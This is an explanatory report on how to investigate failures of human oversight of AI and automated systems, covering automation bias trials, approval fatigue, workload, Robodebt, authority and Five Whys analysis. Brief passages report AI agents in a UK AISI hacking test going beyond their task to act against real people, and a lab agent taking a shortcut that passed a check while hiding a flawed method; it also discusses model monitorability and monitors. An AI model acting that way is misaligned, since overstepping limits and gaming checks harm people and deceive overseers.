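A reviewer who does not know that the system misreads payslips has little reason to open one. Investigators can check the course materials to see whether her training covered this weakness, and interview her to find out whether she understood it. If she can explain the weakness the day after the failure, she already knew about it, and something else stopped her from acting on it.

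An overseer may also know about an intervention without having practised it. One job that Gaube and colleagues assign to overseers is handover, in which a human takes over because the AI system has failed or reached the limits of its competence. Suppose the benefits system starts refusing every applicant from one district. The reviewer knows that she may suspend the batch but has never done it. By the time she has found the right menu and phoned a colleague to check, the refusal letters have gone out. Investigators can measure how long she took to suspend the batch after noticing the problem, then time somebody who has practised the same task. If that person is just as slow because the menu is confusing, the cause is technical. If both have to wait for a manager's permission, the cause is authority.

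Overseers can also lose skills by relying on AI. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". The best measurements conflict. They come from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports on a Polish study of 19 endoscopists and 1,443 procedures done without AI. The detection rate in these procedures fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after the doctors started using AI in others. The study compared an earlier period with a later one, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the fall.

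Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such loss in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with the software, and recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Inexperienced doctors found one in 31.9 percent of colonoscopies before the software, 39.5 percent with it and 36.3 percent after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients and doctors, the final figure was no different from the first. Experienced doctors stayed between 27 and 28 percent throughout. The trial was too small to rule out a decline, as the confidence interval for experienced doctors would allow a fall from 28 to about 23 percent.

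An investigator therefore can't assume that an overseer has lost skill just because she has worked with an AI system for a long time. The investigator would need to compare her earlier and current results without the system. If she was never good at the task, the cause is a gap in competence or in her original training. Both studies also involved doctors who kept examining patients themselves. An overseer who only confirms recommendations gets less practice than they did and might lose more skill.

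### Whether training and warnings reduced the errors

Physicians with general training in AI were still misled by wrong advice in the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. In 2025 they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The group with the planted errors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with unaltered advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points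 (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the errors without removing them, or it may have done nothing. Automation bias also may not explain the whole gap between the groups. The comparison group had good advice on all six cases, so the physicians who were shown planted errors could have scored lower because they had less help. A third group without any AI would have separated the effect of bad advice from the effect of not having good advice.

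Warnings about particular cases did help in a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a colour-coded accuracy rating produced by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be slight or substantial.

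Because the trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, it can't show which of them worked. The traffic light seems more likely because it told the physicians which recommendations to doubt. It would fail if the rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT. *Trusting the Tool* mentions that having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. This takes more of the overseer's time, but it produces the record of initial judgments that investigators usually lack.

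Poor training may still have contributed to a reviewer's error even if the office once told its reviewers that "the system can make mistakes". But the error alone does not prove that the training was poor, since people with far more instruction have also followed wrong advice.

### Long watches and rare errors

Workload problems can come from too little activity as well as too much. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) defines the vigilance decrement as a decline in a person's likelihood of spotting rare but relevant events the longer they keep watch. According to *Quantitative description of cognitive fatigue in repetitive monotonous tasks* (2026), the leading explanation is resource theory, which holds that even simple monitoring is demanding because it requires unbroken attention, and that this effort gradually uses up limited mental resources.

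Railways have long used pedals or buttons that drivers must press at intervals to confirm that they are awake. According to the work on train drivers, these devices detect lost vigilance poorly because drivers learn to respond automatically, even when they are no longer fully aware of the situation. The same caution applies to an oversight log, since a reviewer at her desk can click through 150 confirmations without reading what she is confirming.

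If most reviewers miss more errors as a shift goes on and fewer after a break, the likely cause is how long they work without a break. If one reviewer misses errors at any hour, the cause is probably specific to that reviewer. An office can collect this evidence with canaries, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes as known items inserted into a system to reveal hidden failures. Here, the canaries would be files with planted errors.

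People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) measured this prevalence effect among people who labelled images. When one image in ten contained the target, participants missed 51.1 percent of targets on average. Miss rates fell as targets became more common, while false alarms rose.

Combining several people's answers usually reduces errors, but it did not reduce misses in the one-in-ten condition. This is because if three people each independently miss 51.1 percent of targets, a majority of them will miss about 51.6 percent. An office that added two reviewers per case and followed the majority would not catch more errors. It would catch more if one reviewer's doubt were enough to reopen a case, but it would also reopen more cases that were fine.

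The medical trials may not show how well overseers perform when errors are rare. The physicians met errors in half of their cases and the radiologists in 12 of 40. Overseers of a system that is wrong once in fifty cases may well miss a larger share of its errors. If they do, a missed error is weak evidence against the person who missed it.

### Repeated requests for approval

Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on a user's computer, often ask permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where, after many such requests, people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving."

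Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of how often people catch a dangerous request. In a test environment, 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

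The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but more than four in five testers approved the command even early in the session, so fatigue from repeated requests can't be the main reason for the misses. Some testers may not have understood the command, and they risked little because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the study to support its move to replace most requests with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

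In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents. This suggests that they can be critical when a question seems worth their time. However, the two rates do not directly measure care, because most commands are safe and people can reject a plan simply because they prefer another.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action allowed 40.3 percent of the overreaching actions. They took about eight seconds per decision on average, but they distinguished between actions. Thirty of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm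 a flight, while only seven allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling. Some may have wanted the call, so not every approval of overreach was necessarily an oversight error.

Another group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They received about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 66.8 percent of the overreaching requests they were asked to decide on. Yan cautions that the groups' approval rates are not strictly comparable, because the rules participants chose determined which requests they saw. The result is still evidence against the idea that sending people fewer requests will alone make them review each one more carefully.

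An investigator should also be careful about treating a long run of approvals as consent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. How closely participants examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time pressure and the consequences. The researchers concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Fatigue is more likely if a user answers faster and rejects fewer requests as a session goes on.

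Sometimes nobody reviews an AI agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about AI agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had set the agent to approve its own actions because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of approval requests per session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do to the files. Switching off approval requests can be a response to workload, but an unclear request is a technical cause, because a rested user with plenty of time would have had the same difficulty.

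### The queue at the benefits office

At the benefits office, a reviewer needs four minutes to read an application carefully, open the documents and compare them with the system's recommendation. The system produces 600 recommendations a day, so checking them all this way would take 40 hours. The office has four reviewers, each with six hours a day after breaks and meetings. That gives it 24 hours, or 2.4 minutes a case.

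Each reviewer receives 150 cases a day but has time to check only 90 properly. She can hurry through all 150 or leave 60 for the next day, when another 150 will arrive. The office would need seven reviewers to check every case properly.

Suppose an investigator opens only the file of the applicant with the payslip. The office's procedure requires reviewers to open every document, but the log shows that the reviewer spent two minutes on the case and never opened the payslip. A colleague who looks at the file finds the mistake at once, partly because he knows there is one to find. The reviewer had taken the course, the screen was working, and she had the power to overturn the recommendation, so on this evidence she was careless.

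The file does not contain the other 149 cases the reviewer had that day. If she had spent four minutes on this one, she would have had less time for the others and might have missed something there. Suppose that 12 of the 600 recommendations are wrong and that hurried checks catch eight. The four reviewers then miss four errors a day, about one each. If each error is investigated separately, most will look like personal lapses in which a reviewer didn't open a document they should have. Staffing largely determines how many errors get through, and chance plays a large part in which reviewer is blamed, whether or not the blame is deserved.

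The arithmetic alone doesn't prove that workload caused this error. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the evidence on time pressure and automation bias as inconsistent, and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. The investigator should therefore look at quieter days, such as those with 300 recommendations, when reviewers could spend 4.8 minutes on each case. If they miss the same share of errors on those days, workload is probably not the cause. If this reviewer misses more errors than any of her three colleagues on the same number and kind of cases, a personnel cause becomes more likely.

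Daily averages can also hide periods when reviewers have less time per case. If 200 of the 600 recommendations arrive in the last hour and the reviewers have to clear them within that hour, each case gets 1.2 minutes, even though the average for the day is still 2.4. The investigator therefore needs the times at which cases arrived as well as the daily total. Finding out why the office had only four reviewers requires a causal analysis such as the Five Whys.

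## Causes that concern the arrangement: procedures, tools and authority

Procedural, technical and authority causes all lie in the arrangement around the overseer. As a rough test for them, investigators can ask whether a rested and well-trained colleague with plenty of time would have failed too. Suppose the benefits office hires three more reviewers, so that every application gets its full four minutes. Wrong refusals could still go out because the office might have no rule for payslips in a foreign currency, the screen might not show which document the system misread, or a reviewer might need a manager's signature to overturn a refusal. Such a colleague would probably have failed in each of these cases.

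### Rules that are missing or that nobody can follow

When no rule covers a case, the reviewer has to improvise, and an investigator who knows the outcome may judge her harshly for it. A rule can also be impossible to follow. The office's procedure requires reviewers to open every document, which takes four minutes, but before the new hires they had only 2.4 minutes. The cause is workload if the office needs the full check, but procedure if a shorter check, say of payslips only, would catch nearly as many errors. Investigators can find out by having someone run the shorter check on old files.

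Some rules set a numerical threshold. Suppose the benefits system gives each recommendation a confidence score and flags those below a threshold. It makes 600 recommendations a day, of which 12 are wrong. The original four reviewers have a combined 24 hours a day and spend four minutes on each flagged file. The table uses invented figures to compare two thresholds.

| Threshold | Files flagged per day | Wrong recommendations flagged | False flags | Time left for each unflagged file |
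|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 | 5 of 12 | 15 (75%) | 2.3 minutes |
| High | 120 | 10 of 12 | 110 (92%) | 2.0 minutes |

The low threshold leaves seven wrong recommendations without a flag. The high one leaves only two, but reviewers learn from it that eleven flags in twelve are false. Somebody has to choose between them based on how much harm a wrong refusal does. If the office kept the supplier's default because nobody knew there was a choice, the errors that follow have a procedural cause. Investigators can easily mistake this cause for inattention, since the log records only that a reviewer passed over a flag.

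### Robodebt and the handover between agencies

Gaps between organisations are harder to see, because each side can believe the other is doing the checking. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used to recover welfare payments, depended on data passing from the tax office to the welfare department. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the scheme averaged people's annual income to find those who might have under-reported their earnings. If a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, averaging would give her 1,000 dollars in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She would seem to have hidden income in every fortnight when she had none. The method was inaccurate and illegal, and the government had to repay around 400,000 people.

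Robodebt was simple automation, not AI. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) described it as business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Algorithms that developers derive from data tend to behave far less predictably, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). Robodebt's rules should therefore have been easier to oversee, but the scheme still ran for years.

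Part of the reason is that the department had taken people out of the process. Information Age reports that this let it raise about as many debts in a week as it had usually raised in a year. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun summed up the Commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop." For individual debts, then, the main failure was that nobody was assigned to oversee them. But officials and lawyers in several agencies were still responsible for whether the scheme as a whole was lawful and accurate. For oversight of the whole scheme, the Commission's 57 recommendations point to procedural causes.

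The Commission wanted the tax office and the welfare department to review their joint data-matching programmes and make sure that every step was properly documented. It also wanted the government to take legal advice on the whole exchange of data. It recommended that the two welfare agencies, one responsible for policy and the other for payments, be required to consult each other on legal advice and disclose it. The Commission also said that a department that receives draft legal advice should, within three months, either have it finalised or record why it decided not to.

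The Commission would have had little reason to recommend documented steps and disclosed advice if the agencies had already been providing them. This evidence is indirect, though, because recommendations describe what the Commission wanted in future.

Investigators can look for this kind of gap by asking each organisation separately who was responsible for a particular check. If the tax office and the welfare department name each other, nobody was responsible for it. Otherwise, the failure may look like carelessness by whoever handled the case last, because their name is on the file. Conversely, an organisation may settle on a procedural cause whenever it can, because a new rule is easy to write. If reviewers skip the present rule because they have no time, they will skip the new one as well.

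### Logs, alerts, displays and stop controls

A missing log is a technical cause that makes other technical causes hard to prove. When a reviewer misses a warning, the system has a record of her decision but often not of what her screen showed. If the benefits system stores only the final decisions, nobody can establish later whether it displayed the low confidence score, and the blame will tend to fall on her.

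A log can also be too long to use. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating AI agents. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. To answer, the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. A user checking their work would have needed half an hour to read the messages at 240 words a minute.

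Alerts can come too late as well as too often. In the 2018 Uber crash, the car first warned its driver 0.2 seconds before impact, according to Chiodo and colleagues' account of the official investigation. Investigators can test whether an alert was late by comparing the time it left for a response with the time a practised person needs.

Some alerts are unstable. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) gives the example of a light that is green when a measurement is above 50 percent and red otherwise. If the measurement hovers around 50, the light keeps changing. A common fix, called hysteresis, is to use two thresholds. For example, the light might turn green only above 55 and red only below 45.

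Larwood and colleagues also imagine an AI tool that advises air traffic controllers on where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. Its recommendation might change too often or take the controller too long to understand. If the tool cannot show how uncertain it is, the next decision becomes harder still. After several bad experiences, one controller may start ignoring the tool, while another may follow its advice without understanding it. An investigator who looks only at their choices could blame stubbornness in the first case and automation bias in the second, although the display led to both. The example is invented, so it cannot show how common such failures are, but it suggests that investigators could replay the screen to other controllers at its original speed and ask what they would have concluded.

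The most convincing evidence that a stop control works is a drill that follows its effect to the end. In the benefits system, pressing "suspend" should keep the letters from going out, and a message on the reviewer's screen does not prove that it will. Even a working control may be the wrong tool. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that oversight can prevent harm only if detecting a problem leads to some form of control, and that some systems run too fast for people to intervene. Its example is a car's fuel injection, for which engineers have to define the limits beforehand. If an investigator finds that an overseer of such a system "reacted too slowly", the cause lies with whoever relied on a live overseer, because any person would have been too slow.

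In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models, had to address weaknesses in its own tools. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents went outside their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests of this kind. Before resuming them, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reassessed its test design.

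The institute was investigating itself, and the agents were in a test rather than everyday use. The second change suggests a technical cause, since people can't stop a test in time if they can't watch it as it runs. The internet access is harder to classify because the institute had granted it deliberately, to give the agents the tools a real attacker would have. It could be a faulty procedure or a reasonable risk, depending on what the staff could have known beforehand.

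### Agents whose work the user cannot see

An AI agent makes many decisions that its user never sees. When OpenAI introduced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control," because they could interrupt or stop a task at any point. Passi and Singh object that a pause button doesn't help people who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it. They argue that to intervene in time, users must know what the system can and cannot do, observe its actions, and be able to control its behaviour. In the systems they examined, builders had put most of their effort into intervention, partly because a confirmation button takes less effort to build than a clear record of what the agent did.

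Their evidence comes largely from a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly was close to the group average, so the result fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's method. An overseer who checked only the answer would have approved it, even though the same method would have given a wrong answer with a less typical fly.

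Passi and Singh recommend showing overseers a few well-chosen cues instead of everything. The laboratory's lead researcher had such a cue for a task about walking flies, a plot of the left and right front legs. The legs should alternate, so if the two lines rise and fall together, something is wrong with the data. He also described an error that the plot could miss. Some programming languages number items from zero and others from one, and an agent that confuses the two can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible. Overseers therefore need another way to find errors that even a good cue doesn't reveal.

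These cases come from one laboratory, where experts examined the agents' work after it was finished. They show how an overseer can miss an error, but not how often this happens. If anything, these conditions made errors easier to catch, since an ordinary user has less expertise and may have to decide while the agent is still working.

Organisations increasingly use a second AI model to monitor the agent and trigger an automatic safeguard or human review. How well this works depends on the agent's monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is functioning as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that in AISI's pre-release tests of advanced models, many of the properties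 that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

The tests examined the models and did not measure how often human overseers failed. But they suggest a technical cause that the usual examples leave out. An overseer could have complete logs and a clear dashboard that no longer contain the signs she needs. A better dashboard would not help her. Investigators would have the same difficulty, because they rely on much of the same evidence. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, treats incident investigation as a part of oversight that could itself degrade.

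### Formal, known and usable authority

An overseer may see a problem but have no way to act on it. "She had the authority" can mean three things, and investigators need different evidence for each.

| Kind of authority | What it means | Evidence at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | The rules allow the overseer to intervene | Job descriptions, contracts, the permissions on her account |
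| Known | She knows that they do | Her answer when an interviewer asks what she may do, before showing her the rules |
| Usable | She has the time, the access and enough protection from reprisal to do it | How often reviewers have intervened, how long it took, and what happened to them afterwards |

A long period without interventions, such as two years in which nobody suspended a batch, may mean that reviewers are afraid to intervene or that they had no reason to. Investigators can usually learn more from what happened the last time somebody tried.

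Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal could cancel individual debts raised by Robodebt but could not stop the scheme from raising more. Numerous rulings at the tribunal's first level rejected income averaging, yet the scheme remained in place until 2019, as Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts. The people who could have ended the scheme needed to hear about these rulings, which required a route for escalation. The Royal Commission recommended that both welfare agencies have a system for identifying significant rulings and bringing them to the attention of senior officials.

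Staff inside the department also had doubts. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who had reservations in 2014, when the scheme was still a proposal, because nobody had tested it. Other public servants told the Royal Commission that they felt silenced when they raised concerns, and some left the public service. Australia's Public Service Commissioner later found that Kathryn Campbell, a former head of the department, had breached the service's rules 12 times, including by failing to respond sufficiently to whistleblowers' complaints and by creating a culture that prevented scrutiny of the scheme (The New Daily, 2024).

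This is the clearest evidence from Robodebt of authority that existed on paper but staff could not use. According to Clarke, the scheme continued for three years after ample evidence accumulated against it. Better detection would therefore have made little difference. An investigator who met only the silent employees might have concluded that they lacked courage or hadn't noticed anything.

A European court case concerned a decision that a human formally made. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. The score is a statistical prediction, which makes it closer to AI than Robodebt's fixed rules, though far simpler than a large language model. EU data protection law generally prohibits basing decisions with legal or similarly serious effects solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the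 lender made the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Chiodo and colleagues interpret this as a case in which the human choice at the end of the process had in effect shrunk to monitoring.

The judgment supports the distinction between formal and usable authority, but the court was interpreting the law and did not ask why a lender's staff follow a score. They may have had no time or permission to depart from it, which would be an authority cause, or they may have trusted it because it was usually right, which would not. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that SCHUFA could have avoided the problem with a system that consulted a human at several points, which might have broken the habit of deferring to the result. They accept that this would make later investigation harder, because the more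 a human and a machine influence each other's steps, the harder it is to tell which of them caused the harm.

### Responsibility without the means to act

Escalation is unclear when an overseer knows that something is wrong but not whom to tell. If nobody is assigned to read the benefits office's shared mailbox for concerns, a reviewer can report a problem there, as the office asked, and nothing will happen. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access, inspect its records, require it to redo the work, escalate a concern or contest a result. They also recommend securing access to the relevant logs before adopting a system, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the supplier's goodwill.

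Without such arrangements, users may be answerable for outcomes they could not have changed. Passi and Singh call this position a "moral crumple zone", a term from Madeleine Clare Elish. The person absorbs the blame for a failure that others shaped, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Manheim and Homewood describe a similar case, in which an organisation includes a human to tick a box although the system "is not actually built to enable or respect their autonomous judgment."

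Reviewers can also use a lack of authority as an excuse. A reviewer who never opened the payslip may say afterwards that nobody would have let her overturn the refusal. This is unlikely to be the reason if her colleagues overturn refusals every week without trouble, but her explanation deserves more weight if none of them has ever overturned one, even if the manual gives her full power to do so.

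### When the causes combine

University of Queensland researchers found that both organisational and technical failures contributed to Robodebt (*How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes*). Most serious failures probably combine causes in this way, and it can help to add up the time each cause took.

In the earlier example, the benefits system processes a batch and refuses every applicant from one district. Suppose the refusals start at noon and the letters leave at one o'clock. The alert arrives after 10 minutes. The reviewer needs another 10 to work out what it means, then waits 60 for her manager's permission to suspend the batch. The suspension takes effect 20 minutes later, which is 100 minutes after the refusals started and 40 minutes after the letters left. An instant alert and a perfectly clear display would save 20 minutes and still be too late. Letting the reviewer decide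 for herself would save 60 and stop the batch with 20 minutes to spare, so authority is the cause most worth correcting in this case.

The answer depends on the timings. If the manager had replied in 25 minutes, the total would have been 65 minutes, and saving a little over five minutes at any step would have stopped the letters. The supplier could then truthfully say that a quicker reply from the manager would have prevented the harm, and the manager could say the same about a quicker alert. An investigation that recorded only one cause would be choosing between two correct explanations.

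Now suppose that the suspend button freezes the reviewer's screen while the supplier's server continues to send letters. The reviewer knows she has permission to stop the batch and is not afraid to use it, but she has no working control to stop it with. If she also had to wait an hour for permission, the office would have to change both the button and the permission procedure. If its contract doesn't require the supplier to provide a working stop control, the office may have to change the contract first.

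Investigators can do this calculation only if the system recorded when the alert appeared, when the reviewer asked for permission and when the suspension took effect. If it recorded only her click on the button, they will know how late she acted but very little about what delayed her.

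## Five Whys and fishbone diagrams

Once investigators have the logs and interviews, they often use one of two simple methods to work back from the harm to its causes. In Five Whys, a team asks why the problem happened, then asks why that cause occurred, and continues for about five rounds. To make a fishbone diagram, a team writes the problem at one end of a line and adds possible causes on branches, so the drawing looks like a fish's skeleton.

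### How Five Whys began and how it works

*The Five Whys Technique* (Serrat, 2009) credits the method to Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of Toyota Industries. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, later explained it with the example of a machine that stopped. As Gemba Academy, a training company, retells the story, the machine had overloaded and blown a fuse. It overloaded because a bearing had too little lubricant. The pump was delivering too little because its rotor was worn, and the rotor was worn because the pump had no strainer to keep out metal shavings. If a mechanic had stopped at the first answer and only replaced the fuse, the new one would soon have blown too.

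A mechanic can inspect everything in this chain. Teruyuki Minoura, a Toyota executive who had worked under Ohno, thought the only correct way to answer a "why" was to observe the process on the spot. *Teruyuki Minoura (Toyota Exec) Talks About Problems with 5-Whys* (Paradies, 2007) quotes him from a Toyota web page that the company has since removed. He complained that people "reel off five causes as quick as a flash by deduction". When he asked five more whys about each cause, he got so many answers that nobody could tell which ones mattered.

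Serrat's version of the method has five steps:

1. The team agrees on a statement of the problem and decides whether anyone else should join.
2. Its members ask why the problem is happening and write down every sensible answer, usually three or four.
3. They ask why about each of those answers and continue for about five rounds, checking each answer before they go on.
4. Among the final answers they look for causes in the system, settle on the most likely one, and ask outsiders whether the reasoning makes sense.
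5. They plan changes that would remove that cause.

The number five is only a rule of thumb. Serrat advises stopping when another "why" produces no more useful information. A University of Illinois guide tells groups to stop when they feel they have found the root cause, or when they need more data or knowledge to continue. The last condition is valuable because it lets a team end a chain with "we don't know yet" instead of a guess.

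### The stopped payment

Suppose the AI system at the benefits office recommends stopping a man's payments because its earnings data still lists a job that has ended. His file contains a letter from his former employer confirming this. A reviewer approves the recommendation, the payments stop, and the man can't pay his rent.

Before anyone asks the first "why", the investigators need the decision log, the written procedure, and a copy of the file and the screen as they were when the reviewer decided. They also need to interview her and her colleagues. They find the following:

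- The reviewer spent two minutes on the case and did not open the letter, although the procedure required it.
- The office still had its original four reviewers, with 2.4 minutes a case for a check that takes four.
- A manager had set their target of 150 cases a day by dividing the daily recommendations among them, and nobody had measured how long a review takes.

The team should include somebody who reviews cases, somebody who knows the AI system and, if possible, a leader from outside the office. The manager has information the team needs, but reviewers may speak less freely about the target in the manager's presence, so separate interviews are safer. The man whose payment stopped may also know something useful, such as when he sent the letter. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) recommends involving patients and relatives in hospital investigations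 for a similar reason, though it notes little evidence on how best to do it.

The wording of the problem can also assume a cause before the analysis begins, as "a reviewer failed to check the file" does. "The office stopped a payment to a man who was entitled to it" describes the error and leaves the cause open.

### Two chains from the same facts

The investigators could build either of these chains.

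| Round | Chain that ends at the reviewer | Chain that ends at the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Why did the payment stop? The reviewer approved a wrong recommendation. | Why did the payment stop? The reviewer approved a wrong recommendation. |
| 2 | Why did she approve it? She thought the man still had a job. | Why did she approve it? She had not opened the employer's letter. |
| 3 | Why did she think so? She relied on the system's summary. | Why not? She spent two minutes on a case that takes four. |
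| 4 | Why did she rely on it? She had not opened the employer's letter. | Why only two? Her target left her 2.4 minutes a case. |
| 5 | Why not? She skipped the required check. | Why was the target so high? The manager set it without measuring review time. |

Every answer in the table fits the evidence. The chains diverge at the second question, where the first team asks what the reviewer believed and the second asks what she did. The first team therefore reaches the unopened letter in round four, with one question left, while the second reaches it in round two. The first chain's last answer, that she skipped the check, also explains very little. It repeats that she didn't open the letter and adds only that a rule required her to.

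The first chain will probably lead to a reminder or a training course, and the second to a new target or more staff.

A worksheet from the US agency that runs Medicare, reprinted in Long-Term Care Survey Alert's *Tool*, has the team test a root cause by asking whether the event would still have happened without it. The first chain does better on this test. If the reviewer had done the check, she would almost certainly have seen the letter. If the manager had measured review time, he might still have set the same target, or the reviewer might have used the extra time for something else. Causes close to the harm tend to pass more easily because less can happen between them and the harm.

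But the office also wants to prevent the next wrong stop, which may involve another reviewer, so the team should test the remedy as well as the cause. A reminder would still leave every reviewer with 2.4 minutes for a four-minute check. Reviewers who obeyed it would each leave 60 of their 150 cases unreviewed that day.

The second chain also needs the comparison with quieter days. Suppose the log shows that this reviewer and her colleagues opened nearly every letter on those days. That would support the link between the target and the short review. If she had skipped letters then too, the fourth answer would not explain the third, and the team would have to look again at her training, her habits or the screen.

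### What can go wrong with a single chain

Some of the most thorough criticism of Five Whys comes from health care, where one critic concluded that investigators should stop using it for root cause analysis. In the critic's example, a patient receives another patient's medicine. One chain of questions leads from an unchecked wristband to a broken printer to the printer's poor design. Another team could ask why two patients with similar names were in the same room, and arrive at a nursing shortage, a norovirus outbreak and a culture of getting the job done at the expense of hygiene. A tree diagram of the same case shows more than 75 causes and contributing factors on 30 pathways, and a single Five Whys chain follows only one of those pathways.

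The number 75 depends on how finely someone divides the causes, and many of those causes may not be worth fixing. The more serious problem is that the method includes no guidance on which answer a team should pursue.

Serrat, who recommends Five Whys, gives an example in which the questions pursue only one of two contributing causes. In 2004 Jeff Bezos visited an Amazon warehouse where a worker had hurt his thumb in a conveyor, and worked through Five Whys at a whiteboard. The worker had put his bag on the conveyor, which started unexpectedly, and he was hurt when he chased the bag. Bezos asked why the bag was there and concluded that the worker had needed a table. Asking why the conveyor started unexpectedly could have led to a warning signal or a guard. The story also includes a recommendation that Amazon look into preventive maintenance, but the chain of questions doesn't lead to it.

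Stopping at five questions is also arbitrary. Ohno's own example arguably needs a sixth, because, as Gemba Academy points out, the metal shavings wore down the rotor and the missing strainer only explains how they got in. A team that skips an intermediate question can get further back in five, as happened in the second chain at the benefits office. The most distant cause also isn't always the best one to fix. The office could change the software to accept a stop only after the reviewer has opened every document. This would address the unopened letter whatever the reason for it, although a reviewer with 2.4 minutes might open the letter without reading it.

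Results also depend on who asks the questions. Serrat lists this as a known weakness, since different teams have found different causes for the same problem. The questioner chooses each question and when to stop. The first chain has an obvious attraction for the manager if the manager leads the inquiry. Peerally and colleagues describe hospital teams that end an analysis at a mutually convenient cause, sometimes leaving out causes they consider beyond the organisation's power to change.

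Peerally and colleagues criticise root cause analysis in general, of which Five Whys is one technique. They object even to the name because it suggests that a single root cause exists. They argue that Five Whys and timelines make this worse by favouring a story in which one event leads to the next, rather than one in which several conditions interact.

They also describe a hospital where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens in a routine cataract operation. The surgeon had brought the right lens into the room, but an assistant had brought another one. Investigators blamed the presence of two lenses and a failed double check. The hospital wrote a protocol that made the surgeon responsible for selecting the lens, and added training, better documentation and a poster. A year later, a different surgeon chose the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient. One case can't show how often root cause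 analysis fails, and nothing links this one specifically to Five Whys. But the first investigators seem to have stopped at who had picked up the lens, without finding out what would catch a wrong choice by anyone.

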